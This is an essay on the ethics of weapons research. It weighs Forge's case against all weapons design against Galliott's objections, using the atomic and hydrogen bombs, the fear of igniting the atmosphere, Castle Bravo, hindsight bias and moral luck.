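Forge defines a thing's primary purpose as what its designer designs it to do. An assault rifle's primary purpose is to kill or injure. If a soldier stops an attack just by pointing the rifle, it has served what Forge calls a derivative purpose, because the threat works only if the rifle can kill. Holding a flower in its barrel to cheer up a barrack room is a secondary purpose, unrelated to what the rifle was designed to do. Deterrence is a derivative purpose, so on this account Rotblat could not have helped to design a bomb whose only purpose was to deter.

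The argument depends on the difference between producing a weapon and designing one. Forge thinks that Soviet factories were right to supply T-34 tanks during the Second World War, because those tanks fought the Germans. But the Soviet Union also used T-34s to put down the East German rising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. The standard German infantry rifle of the early war years was based on Paul Mauser's 1898 design, and German killing squads used it when they shot at least a million people in the Soviet Union. Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for those murders. He holds a designer responsible for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in that conflict, but always responsible for providing the means.

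This is why a good motive does not excuse the designer. A chemist may want only to protect her country, but she cannot design a nerve agent that can be used only for protection. Forge says that wanting one's work to have only justifiable uses is no excuse, because nobody can design a weapon that can be used only in justifiable ways.

The argument does not depend on pacifism. In his 2019 book, Forge does not deny that people and states may defend themselves. He points out that a pacifist could even accept some weapons research if its purpose were to prevent wars by deterrence. Forge, by contrast, can allow a country to fight a just war with the weapons it has, but not to design new ones.

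Forge's claim that there are no defensive weapons holds up well against the obvious counterexample, a system that shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. American engineers began work on one in 1959. No such system could stop every missile, but it might stop the few an enemy still had after a surprise attack. A government with such a shield might therefore be tempted to attack first, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences largely for that reason. Henschke (2017) argues in *Weapons for pacifism* that there may be a moral duty to design weapons that serve peace, and he considers, among other types, a space defence like President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. The history of missile defence suggests that such a weapon would serve peace only in some hands and at some times, which is what Forge claims.

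### From rarely to never

Forge's conclusion used to be milder. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) said his account was not "absolutist" and allowed engineers to work on a weapon if there was a strong assurance that people would use it only as a just means in a just cause. In *Designed to Kill*, Forge (2013) argued that every attempt to justify taking part in weapons research fails. His 2019 book, which has almost the same title as the 2004 paper, calls the work morally unjustifiable. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who reviewed both books, takes Forge to mean that inventing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. By 2021 Forge wanted to ban all weapons research.

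Forge's conclusion changed much more than his moral principle, which still allows people to cause harm in order to prevent at least as much. He changed his view of what a designer can know. In 2004 he required designers to have an assurance that would be hard to get, and in his later work he requires one that nobody could ever get. Someone who accepts his principle can therefore reject his conclusion by showing that designers sometimes know enough.

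Forge also sets a stricter test than his own principle does. The principle requires that a design prevent at least as much harm as it causes. But when he applies it to the T-34, he asks whether the designer could have good reason to believe that the tank would have *only* justified uses. A design could have some terrible uses and still prevent far more harm than it caused, as a medicine can even if it kills a few patients.

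The T-34 plainly fails the stricter test. The risings of 1953 and 1956 do not settle whether it passes the test in Forge's own principle, because the Soviet Union killed a few thousand people in suppressing them, while the German invasion that the tank helped to defeat killed more than twenty million. But North Korea also used T-34s to invade the South in 1950, starting a war that killed millions. It is hard to say how much of the credit or blame belongs to the tank, since all these armies would have used some other tank without it. Weighing these harms and benefits is difficult even with hindsight, and the designers had to decide in the 1930s.

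Forge can use that difficulty to defend his conclusion without the stricter test. A designer needs a justification because she is providing the means to harm, and if nobody can add up the consequences, she doesn't have one. Forge's critics can answer that people make many serious decisions without being able to add up the distant consequences, and that we usually ask them to act on their best estimate. A designer who knows that an invasion is likely, and knows nothing definite about 1953, has better evidence for building than against it. The two sides disagree about what she should do when the evidence is incomplete. Forge's rule that she must then refrain is a moral choice that the T-34 and Mauser examples do not establish.

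### Galliott's objections

Galliott agrees with Forge that designers are responsible for the uses they intend or could reasonably foresee, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that responsible people should stay in the work and shape it. He argues that their skills and resources oblige them to act, and that a less reputable manufacturer may take over if they withdraw. This is the careful-builder argument, and it has the same weaknesses.

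He also objects that a blanket ban ignores designs that reduce harm. A guided weapon could recognise the Red Cross symbol and abort the strike, or a gun could fire only for its owner. Forge's argument is weakest against designs like these. His main worry is that a design will spread, but if every army copied a device that made its missiles avoid hospitals, fewer patients would die. Forge could reply that improving a weapon is still weapons research, but fitting such a device to an existing missile does not seem to provide a new means to harm anyone.

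Galliott's other examples are less convincing. He complains that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans armies from using tear gas in war, so soldiers may have to kill people they could have driven off. But American troops in Vietnam often used tear gas to force people out of shelters and into the line of fire. Galliott also hopes autonomous weapons will make governments more willing to intervene in humanitarian crises, since fewer of their soldiers would die. If so, they would probably also make governments more willing to fight for worse reasons.

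He then argues that Forge's reasoning would condemn car designers, since cars kill people too. Forge replies that if a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, nobody blames the person who designed the truck, because killing is not the truck's primary purpose. This seems right, but it means that Forge's argument does not cover the ferret flu viruses or a general-purpose AI system unless somebody makes them to do harm.

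The most serious objection is that scientists who refuse to design weapons may leave a just state at the mercy of an unjust one. Galliott raises this as a point about real politics and thinks Forge's morality belongs in something close to a utopia. Forge answers that if everyone accepted a ban on AI weapons, there would be none, which would be good. That is true but does not help a country whose enemies have not accepted the ban. He also says that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so a scientist who refuses to design a weapon is not responsible for what the enemy does next.

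Forge's principles still allow a country to defend itself with old designs, which might be enough for a while. Forge thinks that if all weapons research stopped, the means to fight wars would eventually disappear. But this is hard to reconcile with his claim that designs last, since factories could keep making T-34s and Kalashnikovs for as long as anyone had the drawings. If only some countries stopped, their enemies would have both the old weapons and the new ones.

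Galliott goes too far in the other direction when he says that a designer might be wrong to refuse work that everyone else has sanctioned, and that politicians are responsible if the public does not endorse it. Either way, the designer's own judgement would count for nothing. That conflicts with his view that designers must answer for what they make, and by his reasoning Rotblat should have stayed at Los Alamos.

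### The German bomb of 1940

If weapons research is never permissible, Frisch and Peierls were wrong to propose the bomb. They were wrong even on Forge's milder 2004 view, because they could give no assurance that the weapon would be used only justly, and they had said themselves that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

The bomb outlasted the German threat, was dropped on Japan and spread to the Soviet Union, which closely fits Forge's argument. Anyone who thinks the builders' reasons in 1940 justify all of this has to explain how.

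But under Forge's principle, the harm that a design would prevent counts as well as the harm it would cause, and in 1940 the harm to prevent was enormous. Invented figures show how hard the comparison is. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that Germany alone would get the bomb, that it would then kill 30 million people, and that an Allied bomb would save half of them. Building one would save 1.5 million lives on average. If building it also created a 1 per cent chance of a later nuclear war that killed 300 million people, it would cause 3 million deaths on average, so it would be wrong. If the chance of the later war were 0.1 per cent, the average would be 300,000 deaths, and building the bomb would be right even after adding the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

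Nobody in 1940 could have distinguished a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance, which supports Forge. But if several countries were likely to build a bomb within a decade or two, the physicists were responsible only for hastening the later danger. That would reduce the harm counted against building the bomb in this calculation, perhaps a great deal. Forge can also point to Rotblat's later belief that no threat would have deterred Hitler, though few people could have been confident of that in 1940.

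Forge's remaining answer is that a physicist who refused to build the bomb would not have been to blame for a German one. Many people would accept this, but it shows only that the physicists had no duty to build the weapon, and Forge needs to show that they had a duty not to. He gives good reasons why they should have been afraid of their own design, but he does not give someone who feared a Nazi monopoly a sufficient reason to do nothing. I doubt that he can derive one from his principle without adding the rule that ignorance always counts against the designer.

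### Scientists who refused some weapons

A scientist can refuse such work without claiming that everyone must. Ludwik Wertenstein, who had supervised Rotblat's research in Poland, did so in August 1939, days before Germany invaded. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), Wertenstein had taught Rotblat that scientists always bear responsibility for the consequences of their work. Rotblat, visiting Poland, showed Wertenstein his rough calculations for a bomb, an idea that had not occurred to him. Wertenstein could find nothing scientifically wrong with them. Rotblat (1985) recalled him saying that he would never do this type of work himself but would not try to influence Rotblat.

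Forge would find Wertenstein's position incomplete, because if the work is wrong for Wertenstein, it should be wrong for Rotblat too. But Wertenstein may have thought the question too uncertain to decide for someone else, or he may have been describing a personal commitment, as Williams's George does when he turns down the chemical-warfare post. Either way, he did not claim to be stating a general rule or deny that the German danger was real.

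Isidor Rabi's refusal of the post at Los Alamos was narrower still, since he refused mainly for the sake of his radar work. He said he had opposed bombing since 1933, when he saw pictures of a Shanghai suburb bombed by the Japanese, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". Yet according to Lamperti, Rabi admitted that his radar work had helped to bomb German cities, which he minded less because the Germans were Nazis. Rabi also visited Los Alamos as a consultant, and accepted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a way to end the war quickly. Forge counts the equipment needed to use a weapon as part of weapons research, so by Forge's standard Rabi probably exchanged one kind of weapons work for another.

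He was more outspoken about the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". In 1949 he sat on the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer that unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build it. The General Advisory Committee (1949) also asked for more material for atomic bombs and greater efforts to make them available for use on the battlefield, so it was not refusing weapons work in general.

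The committee's objection began with how the Super would work. An atomic bomb would heat a mass of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a larger explosion, so only the difficulty of delivering the weapon limited its power. The committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even. It estimated that one bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, and concluded that nobody could use such a weapon only against military targets.

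The members disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make, and attached two separate opinions:

| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Oppenheimer, Conant, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley | Fermi and Rabi |
| Main objection | The danger to mankind wholly outweighs any military advantage | Starting the programme is wrong on fundamental ethical principles |
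| View of the weapon | It might become a weapon of genocide, and nobody should ever produce it | It is almost a weapon of genocide, and evil "in any light" |
| Proposal | The United States should renounce it and so set an example | The President should call it wrong and invite other nations to pledge not to build it |
| If the Soviet Union built one | Atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals | Atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals |

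Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language than the other members, yet they wanted a weaker commitment. Their annex did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused to join the pledge, but the main report said that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, which the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent to Truman, the commissioners described Fermi and Rabi as favouring renunciation only if the Soviet Union also gave its pledge.

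If the weapon is evil in any light, it is hard to see how a Soviet refusal to renounce it could make building it right. Perhaps Fermi and Rabi thought that the bomb's existence would be evil whoever had it, and that a mutual pledge was the likeliest way to keep it from being built. Fermi testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that one should try to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). That would explain the pledge, but it leaves open what to do if outlawing the bomb fails. Fermi helped with calculations for the hydrogen bomb after Truman decided to go ahead.

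The majority's "never" was also less firm than it looks. In the next sentence, they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of such a weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". In extracts from the hearing in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, though the report had said the majority wanted an unqualified commitment. Pressed on the annex he had signed, he conceded that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. By the time of the hearing he had dropped his opposition, after Teller's work in 1951 showed how to make the bomb.

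Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, also advised against building the Super. Gordon Dean, one of the other two, made a practical version of the argument about just and unjust states. He told Truman that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control first, and to build the bomb if that failed.

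Lilienthal thought that the Super could not do significantly more damage to Russia than the existing atomic bombs. Henry Smyth, another commissioner, pointed out that a decision against the weapon would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Smyth's point keeps the most persuasive part of Forge's argument, that nobody can take back a design, without forbidding all weapons research. It is not a complete answer to Dean, because a country that waits may find its enemy years ahead.

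Truman sided with Dean. The physicist Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advisers Truman overruled had been basically correct. Unlike Frisch and Peierls in 1940, those advisers could reject the hydrogen bomb and rely on atomic bombs to answer an enemy who built one.

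## What the builders could foresee

By 1949, the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities and a rival country copy the weapon. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls had only their own calculations. A builder who knew what would follow is more to blame than one who could not have known.

### Grades of foresight

A chemist developing a nerve agent intends it to be able to kill, because her specification requires it. She also foresees that a few of the workers who fill the shells will get sick, though she does not want them to. She never checks how fast the agent corrodes its storage drums, and ten years later they leak. She did not foresee the leak, but it was foreseeable, because a reasonable chemist with her knowledge would have checked. The agent also breaks down in the soil into a substance that kills bees, by a mechanism biologists discover only thirty years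 later. That harm was unforeseeable, and nobody would blame her for it.

Recklessness and negligence fall in the middle of this scale. Heather Douglas says scientists, like everyone else, must avoid both. The chemist was negligent about the drums, and she would have been reckless if she had known that they might leak and had stored them beside a village to save money. Fouchier knew that his virus might escape, so whether he was reckless depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

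Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how specifically we describe it. Nobody in 1940 could have foreseen the bombing of Nagasaki, but Frisch and Peierls foresaw a bomb that would destroy the centre of a city. Forge is right that a designer cannot know all the uses of her design, but she usually knows what kind of harm it will do, which is often enough to blame her for it. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame for a shooting even if they could not have known which child would pick it up.

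### Double effect

Moral philosophers have long held that there is a difference between harm a person intends and harm she only foresees. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the thirteenth century, says that a person may do something with a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act is permissible in itself.
2. She intends only the good effect.
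3. The bad effect is not her means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad.

The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a munitions factory, knowing that families who live next door will die. The other attacks the families to break the enemy's morale. If the families somehow survived, only the second pilot would have failed. The doctrine may therefore excuse the first pilot but not the second, even if they kill the same number of people.

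The warning about civilians in the Frisch-Peierls memorandum does not by itself rule out a defence by double effect, since the doctrine applies to foreseen harm. It is harder to meet the third condition, that the harm must not be the means to the good end. Threatening a German city with the bomb is meant to deter Hitler by making him expect the deaths of its inhabitants. Nobody dies if the threat works, but if it fails and the government carries it out, the deaths are the punishment it promised, not a side effect. The doctrine could more easily cover an attack on a naval base, which Frisch and Peierls had also considered.

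The case is clearer for 1945. On 31 May Stimson's Interim Committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses, and that the bomb should make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Destroying the city was therefore part of the method. A defender may answer that the committee needed to shock the Japanese but did not need to kill them. Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Truman in 1956, rejected this kind of answer. She thought that people could not rid themselves of an intention by privately directing their minds to something else.

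Walzer accepts the doctrine of double effect only with the added requirement that the attacker try to reduce the harm to civilians, even at some sacrifice. A serious attempt to devise a demonstration would have been such an effort. The physicists of 1940 had less to do with choosing a target, so it is less clear that they were wrong under the doctrine. But they can hardly use it as a defense, because they had looked for a use that would spare civilians and found none.

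### Three forecasts

Frisch and Peierls predicted what one bomb would do. Others tried to predict what would happen to a world that had such bombs.

Frederick Soddy, the first of them, had shown with Ernest Rutherford that radioactive atoms release energy as they change into other elements. In a 1904 lecture to British military engineers, he suggested that all heavy matter probably held as much energy as radium. Whoever learned to release it, he said, would possess "a weapon by which he could destroy the Earth if he chose", as quoted by Today in Science History. He did not know how this could be done, and leading physicists doubted for decades that it could. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, assured the public in 1930 that nature had made such a disaster impossible, and in 1933 Rutherford called talk of power from atoms "moonshine".

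H. G. Wells took the idea more seriously. In *Chapter the First* of his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), he named Soddy among the scientists who had raised the problem of releasing atomic energy. In the novel, a fictional scientist solves it in 1933, and nations later fight a war with atomic bombs. Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Wells's forecast helped bring about what it predicted, because it reached someone able to act on it. Soddy came to think that scientists shared the guilt. In 1953, in a passage quoted by *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*, he wrote that scientists, like others, had been incapable of accepting responsibility for the upheavals their work had caused.

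Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, learned of the Anglo-American project only after he escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) reprints much of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944. He argued that any advantage the bomb gave its makers would be temporary, and that without an agreement nations would compete in secret to make more. Such an agreement would require countries to open their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another, which none would do without a guarantee of its own safety. He wanted the Allies to raise the matter early, while they still needed each other. In a second memorandum, written in March 1945, he warned that raising it after the bomb was ready might look like coercion.

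Bohr reached the most powerful readers of the three but had the least success. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), dated 22 May, he warned the Prime Minister how the bomb would change relations between countries. Roosevelt gave him a long and friendly interview in August. A month later Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Three days later, Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush that Justice Felix Frankfurter had come to him with worries about the project after the war. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), the President had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

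Szilard and six colleagues in Chicago made the most exact forecast in *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945. They expected the arms race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of a bomb. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even. They also saw that dropping the bomb would help a rival, who would otherwise have to work by guesswork, without knowing that a bomb would work. So even someone who thought the race inevitable had a reason to delay using the bomb.

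The Chicago scientists were too late to have much influence. The museum article *The Franck Report* notes that the Interim Committee had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan without warning. Compton sent the scientists' report to Stimson's office with a note that it neglected the lives that using the bomb early might save, and there is no good evidence that Stimson read it. A military censor later inked out one sentence and changed "a million times more destructive" to a thousand times.

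| Forecast | What was right | What was wrong | Who read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soddy, 1904: whoever releases the energy in atoms could destroy the Earth | Atoms hold enough energy for weapons of a new order | It took a large state to make the weapon, and no bomb so far could destroy the Earth | Wells, and through him Szilard |
| Bohr, 1944: nations will compete in secret unless they agree on openness | The wartime alliance broke up and the competition followed | He thought agreement could hardly fail if the Allies raised it early, and overrated how easily other nations would build bombs | Roosevelt and Churchill, who refused |
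| *The Franck Report*, 1945: rivals will catch up in three or four years and draw even in eight to ten | The Soviet Union tested a bomb after four years | It drew even in numbers only in the late 1970s, and the war the authors thought likely has not come | The scientific panel; probably not Stimson |

It is hard to say whether Bohr was right to hope for an agreement, because nobody tried what he proposed. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, and negotiations in the United Nations failed after the war. Bohr would have said that those negotiations came too late. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he knew enough about Russia, where he had close friends, to be sure that the alliance would not last after the war, but he expected the industrial effort to become easier for other nations than it did. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

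The Chicago scientists underestimated how quickly bombs would become more powerful, and they were too gloomy about how bombs would be used. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be available in ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that size. They did not mention the hydrogen bomb, and within nine years the United States had exploded one about 750 times as powerful as the bomb they described. They feared that an enemy would hide bombs in American cities and set them all off at once, which has not happened. They also proposed scattering the country's population and industry so widely that an attack would not be worthwhile, but the United States did not do this.

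Hardly anyone in 1945 expected more than eighty years to pass without another nuclear attack. The strategist Bernard Brodie came closest, arguing in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to prevent wars, but even he did not promise that they would succeed. Scholars still disagree about why no other attack has happened. Fear of retaliation probably helped, as did a growing sense that these weapons are unlike any others. Luck helped too, most obviously in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had nuclear warheads.

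### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The worst outcome the bomb's builders considered was the end of all life. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller told theorists meeting under Oppenheimer at Berkeley that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If one patch of burning air heated the next enough to ignite it, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who was in charge of much of the bomb research. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided that the danger of a German bomb meant they had to continue while they tried to work out the risk.

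Air can keep burning in this way only if, at some temperature, the energy released by fusing nitrogen nuclei heats it faster than it cools. Hot air cools mainly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the surrounding air. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon concluded that there was no such temperature.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report that the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences dates to April 1946, nine months after the first test. Where they lacked data, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every sufficiently violent collision would cause a reaction. They still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained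 at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Only a bomb with a volume of more than a thousand cubic metres could heat enough air to that temperature. Even then, the air would lose further energy through Compton scattering, in which radiation picks up energy from the hot electrons and carries it away.

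The three concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that they left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

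The figure of about three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been greater than that, and that calculation had shown it to be slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* instead gives the odds as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

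Neither number could have come from the physics, because Konopinski and his colleagues calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived Compton's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

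Bethe was probably right about the air, but a calculation can itself be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of disaster, they say, has two parts:

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

If the calculations were sound, Bethe's "impossible" means the risk of igniting the atmosphere was zero. But suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a one in a thousand chance that they contained a serious flaw and, if they did, a one in a hundred chance that the air would burn. The total risk would then be ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. For very small risks, most of the danger may come from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

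Compton's limit is also a moral judgement. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and nobody had asked them to accept the risk. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, not counting the generations that would never have lived. Many AI researchers put the chance that their own field will end in catastrophe far higher. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative.

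### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the 1954 article *Experiment in Annihilation*, which relied on press reports, the bomb's designers expected four to six megatons and got about fourteen. The official figure is fifteen, two and a half times the upper end of the forecast.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. Neutrons from the explosion split one form of lithium, lithium-6, and produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. About 60 per cent of the lithium was another form, lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, and each split yields tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore had much more fuel than its designers had calculated, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium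 around it.

Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands in the Marshalls, and officials did not evacuate the people of Rongelap until two days later. It also fell on the 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September. The designers' mistake looks like negligence at most, since experiments could have shown what fast neutrons do to lithium-7. The decision to fire was worse, because officials had known for some hours that the winds had become less favourable.

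An error as large as the one at Bikini would have exceeded the narrowest margin in the atmosphere calculation, a factor of 1.6. But the bomb designers had made a best estimate and left out a reaction they believed to be unimportant. Konopinski and his colleagues were looking for an upper limit, so they counted every doubtful reaction at full strength. Their conclusion could still hold if they had made many mistakes about nitrogen, but not if the air could burn in some way nobody had thought of, so they had good reason to ask for more work.

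Experts can therefore deserve confidence on one question and very little on another, even in the same laboratory. It helps to ask whether they had tested anything similar and which way any error would go. Before March 1954, nobody had exploded a bomb with this fuel on anything like that scale.

### Hindsight

The mistake at Bikini seems obvious once one knows about lithium-7. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who later joined W. Ian Lipkin in defending gain-of-function research, measured this effect of hindsight. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with Israeli students.

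In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups each read a final sentence that stated a different outcome as fact, so three of them were given a false one. Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events. In all of them, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

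The students also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the sentence saying that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

In the second experiment, 80 students were told an outcome and asked to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who had not been told the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the probability the others had given it by 8.7 points. People who know an outcome judge poorly what they would have thought beforehand and what somebody else should have thought.

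FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect in 2021, but the other two, in 2024 and 2025, found little or none. Many other studies have found hindsight bias with different materials, so the general tendency is better established than the size of the original effect.

People who judge the atomic scientists can make this mistake in both directions. In 1945 General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, and he had better information about uranium supplies than the Chicago scientists did. Yet the Soviet test of 1949 makes the forecast of June 1945 look like something every competent person should have known. The best protection is to rely on papers written before the outcome, such as the memoranda of 1940 and 1944, and to read the failed forecasts as well as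 the successful ones.

Hindsight can also make a danger that never materialised look as if it had never existed. Shortly after the war, *Time* reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In an article from about the same time, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, he argued that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be rarer than those in stars, which burn very slowly. By 1976 he was calling ignition impossible. In Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he says he had been completely certain before the first test. Perhaps he had been, and chose milder words for the senators. But he may also have misremembered. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Asked later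 to recall their predictions, they overstated how confident they had been of the things that did happen.

The same caution applies to the long absence of nuclear war. Fischhoff remarks that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was nil, or 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent. We can infer a little more from eighty years without one. If the risk had been 10 per cent every year, the chance of getting through eighty years would have been less than 1 in 4,000, so a steady risk that high is hard to believe. If it had been 1 per cent, the chance would have been about 45 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that no sensible person would have accepted for the sake of having the bomb.

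### Moral luck

If the Cuban crisis had ended in a nuclear war, the survivors would probably have judged Frisch and Peierls far more harshly, even though the two men would have written the same memorandum with the same knowledge and fears. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. We ordinarily think that people deserve blame only for what they can control, yet we blame them for results that depend partly on chance. In Nagel's example, a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked will blame himself if he cannot stop and kills a child who runs into the road. He would have been just as negligent if no child had run out, but he would have had much less to reproach himself for.

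Nagel thought that luck in one's circumstances matters too. A man who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if he had emigrated to Argentina before 1933. The physicists had luck of this kind. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues worked on uranium for Germany, and historians still disagree about whether they wanted to give Hitler a bomb. If they did, they escaped the guilt of using one because their project failed. The refugees in Birmingham were lucky to face an enemy that almost everyone now agrees it was right to fight.

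One response is that results only seem to matter because they are evidence of how great the risk was. When a driver kills somebody, we suspect that he was going faster than he admits. That is often reasonable, but it works badly for the makers of the atomic bomb, since whether a crisis in 1962 ended in war reveals almost nothing about what two physicists knew in 1940. Their own papers are much better evidence. It is therefore fairer to base blame on what a builder intended, foresaw or should have noticed than on how things turned out.

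Williams thought that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from any spectator, and that we would think less of him if he did not. He called this feeling agent-regret. Otto Hahn is a good example. He and Strassmann were not looking for a weapon in 1938 and could not reasonably have expected one. Soddy had given his warning 34 years earlier, but nobody could tell from it which experiment would matter. When Hahn heard about Hiroshima, as a prisoner of the British, he said that he felt personally responsible for the deaths, and that he had contemplated suicide when he first saw what his discovery might lead to. He had much more to answer for in helping Haber to use gas in the First World War, because he had known what the gas was for.

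## Whether stated motives were the real ones

Hahn's words about Hiroshima survive because British intelligence officers hid microphones in the house where they held him. Few weapon makers have left evidence of that kind. Most explained themselves in letters, speeches and memoirs, and knew who their audience would be. Their actions after the stated reason had gone are a better guide to their real motives. The physicists who joined the bomb project out of fear of Germany lost that reason during the last year or so of the war in Europe.

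### The end of the German threat

In the autumn of 1943 the US Army set up Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies in search of German laboratories, uranium and physicists. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its chief scientist. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the team in Paris in 1944 that he thought the Germans had made little progress. In late November, after examining what German physicists had left behind in Strasbourg, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.

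American leaders' fear of a German bomb had been fading for some time, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. It peaked in mid-1942, when Arthur Compton warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere, since Werner Heisenberg's movements were easy to follow and there was no sign of the industry a bomb would need. The British told the Americans, but General Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite grounds for doubt remained. In February Secretary of War Stimson told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but in June he told some of the same men that it had been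 in a serious race early on.

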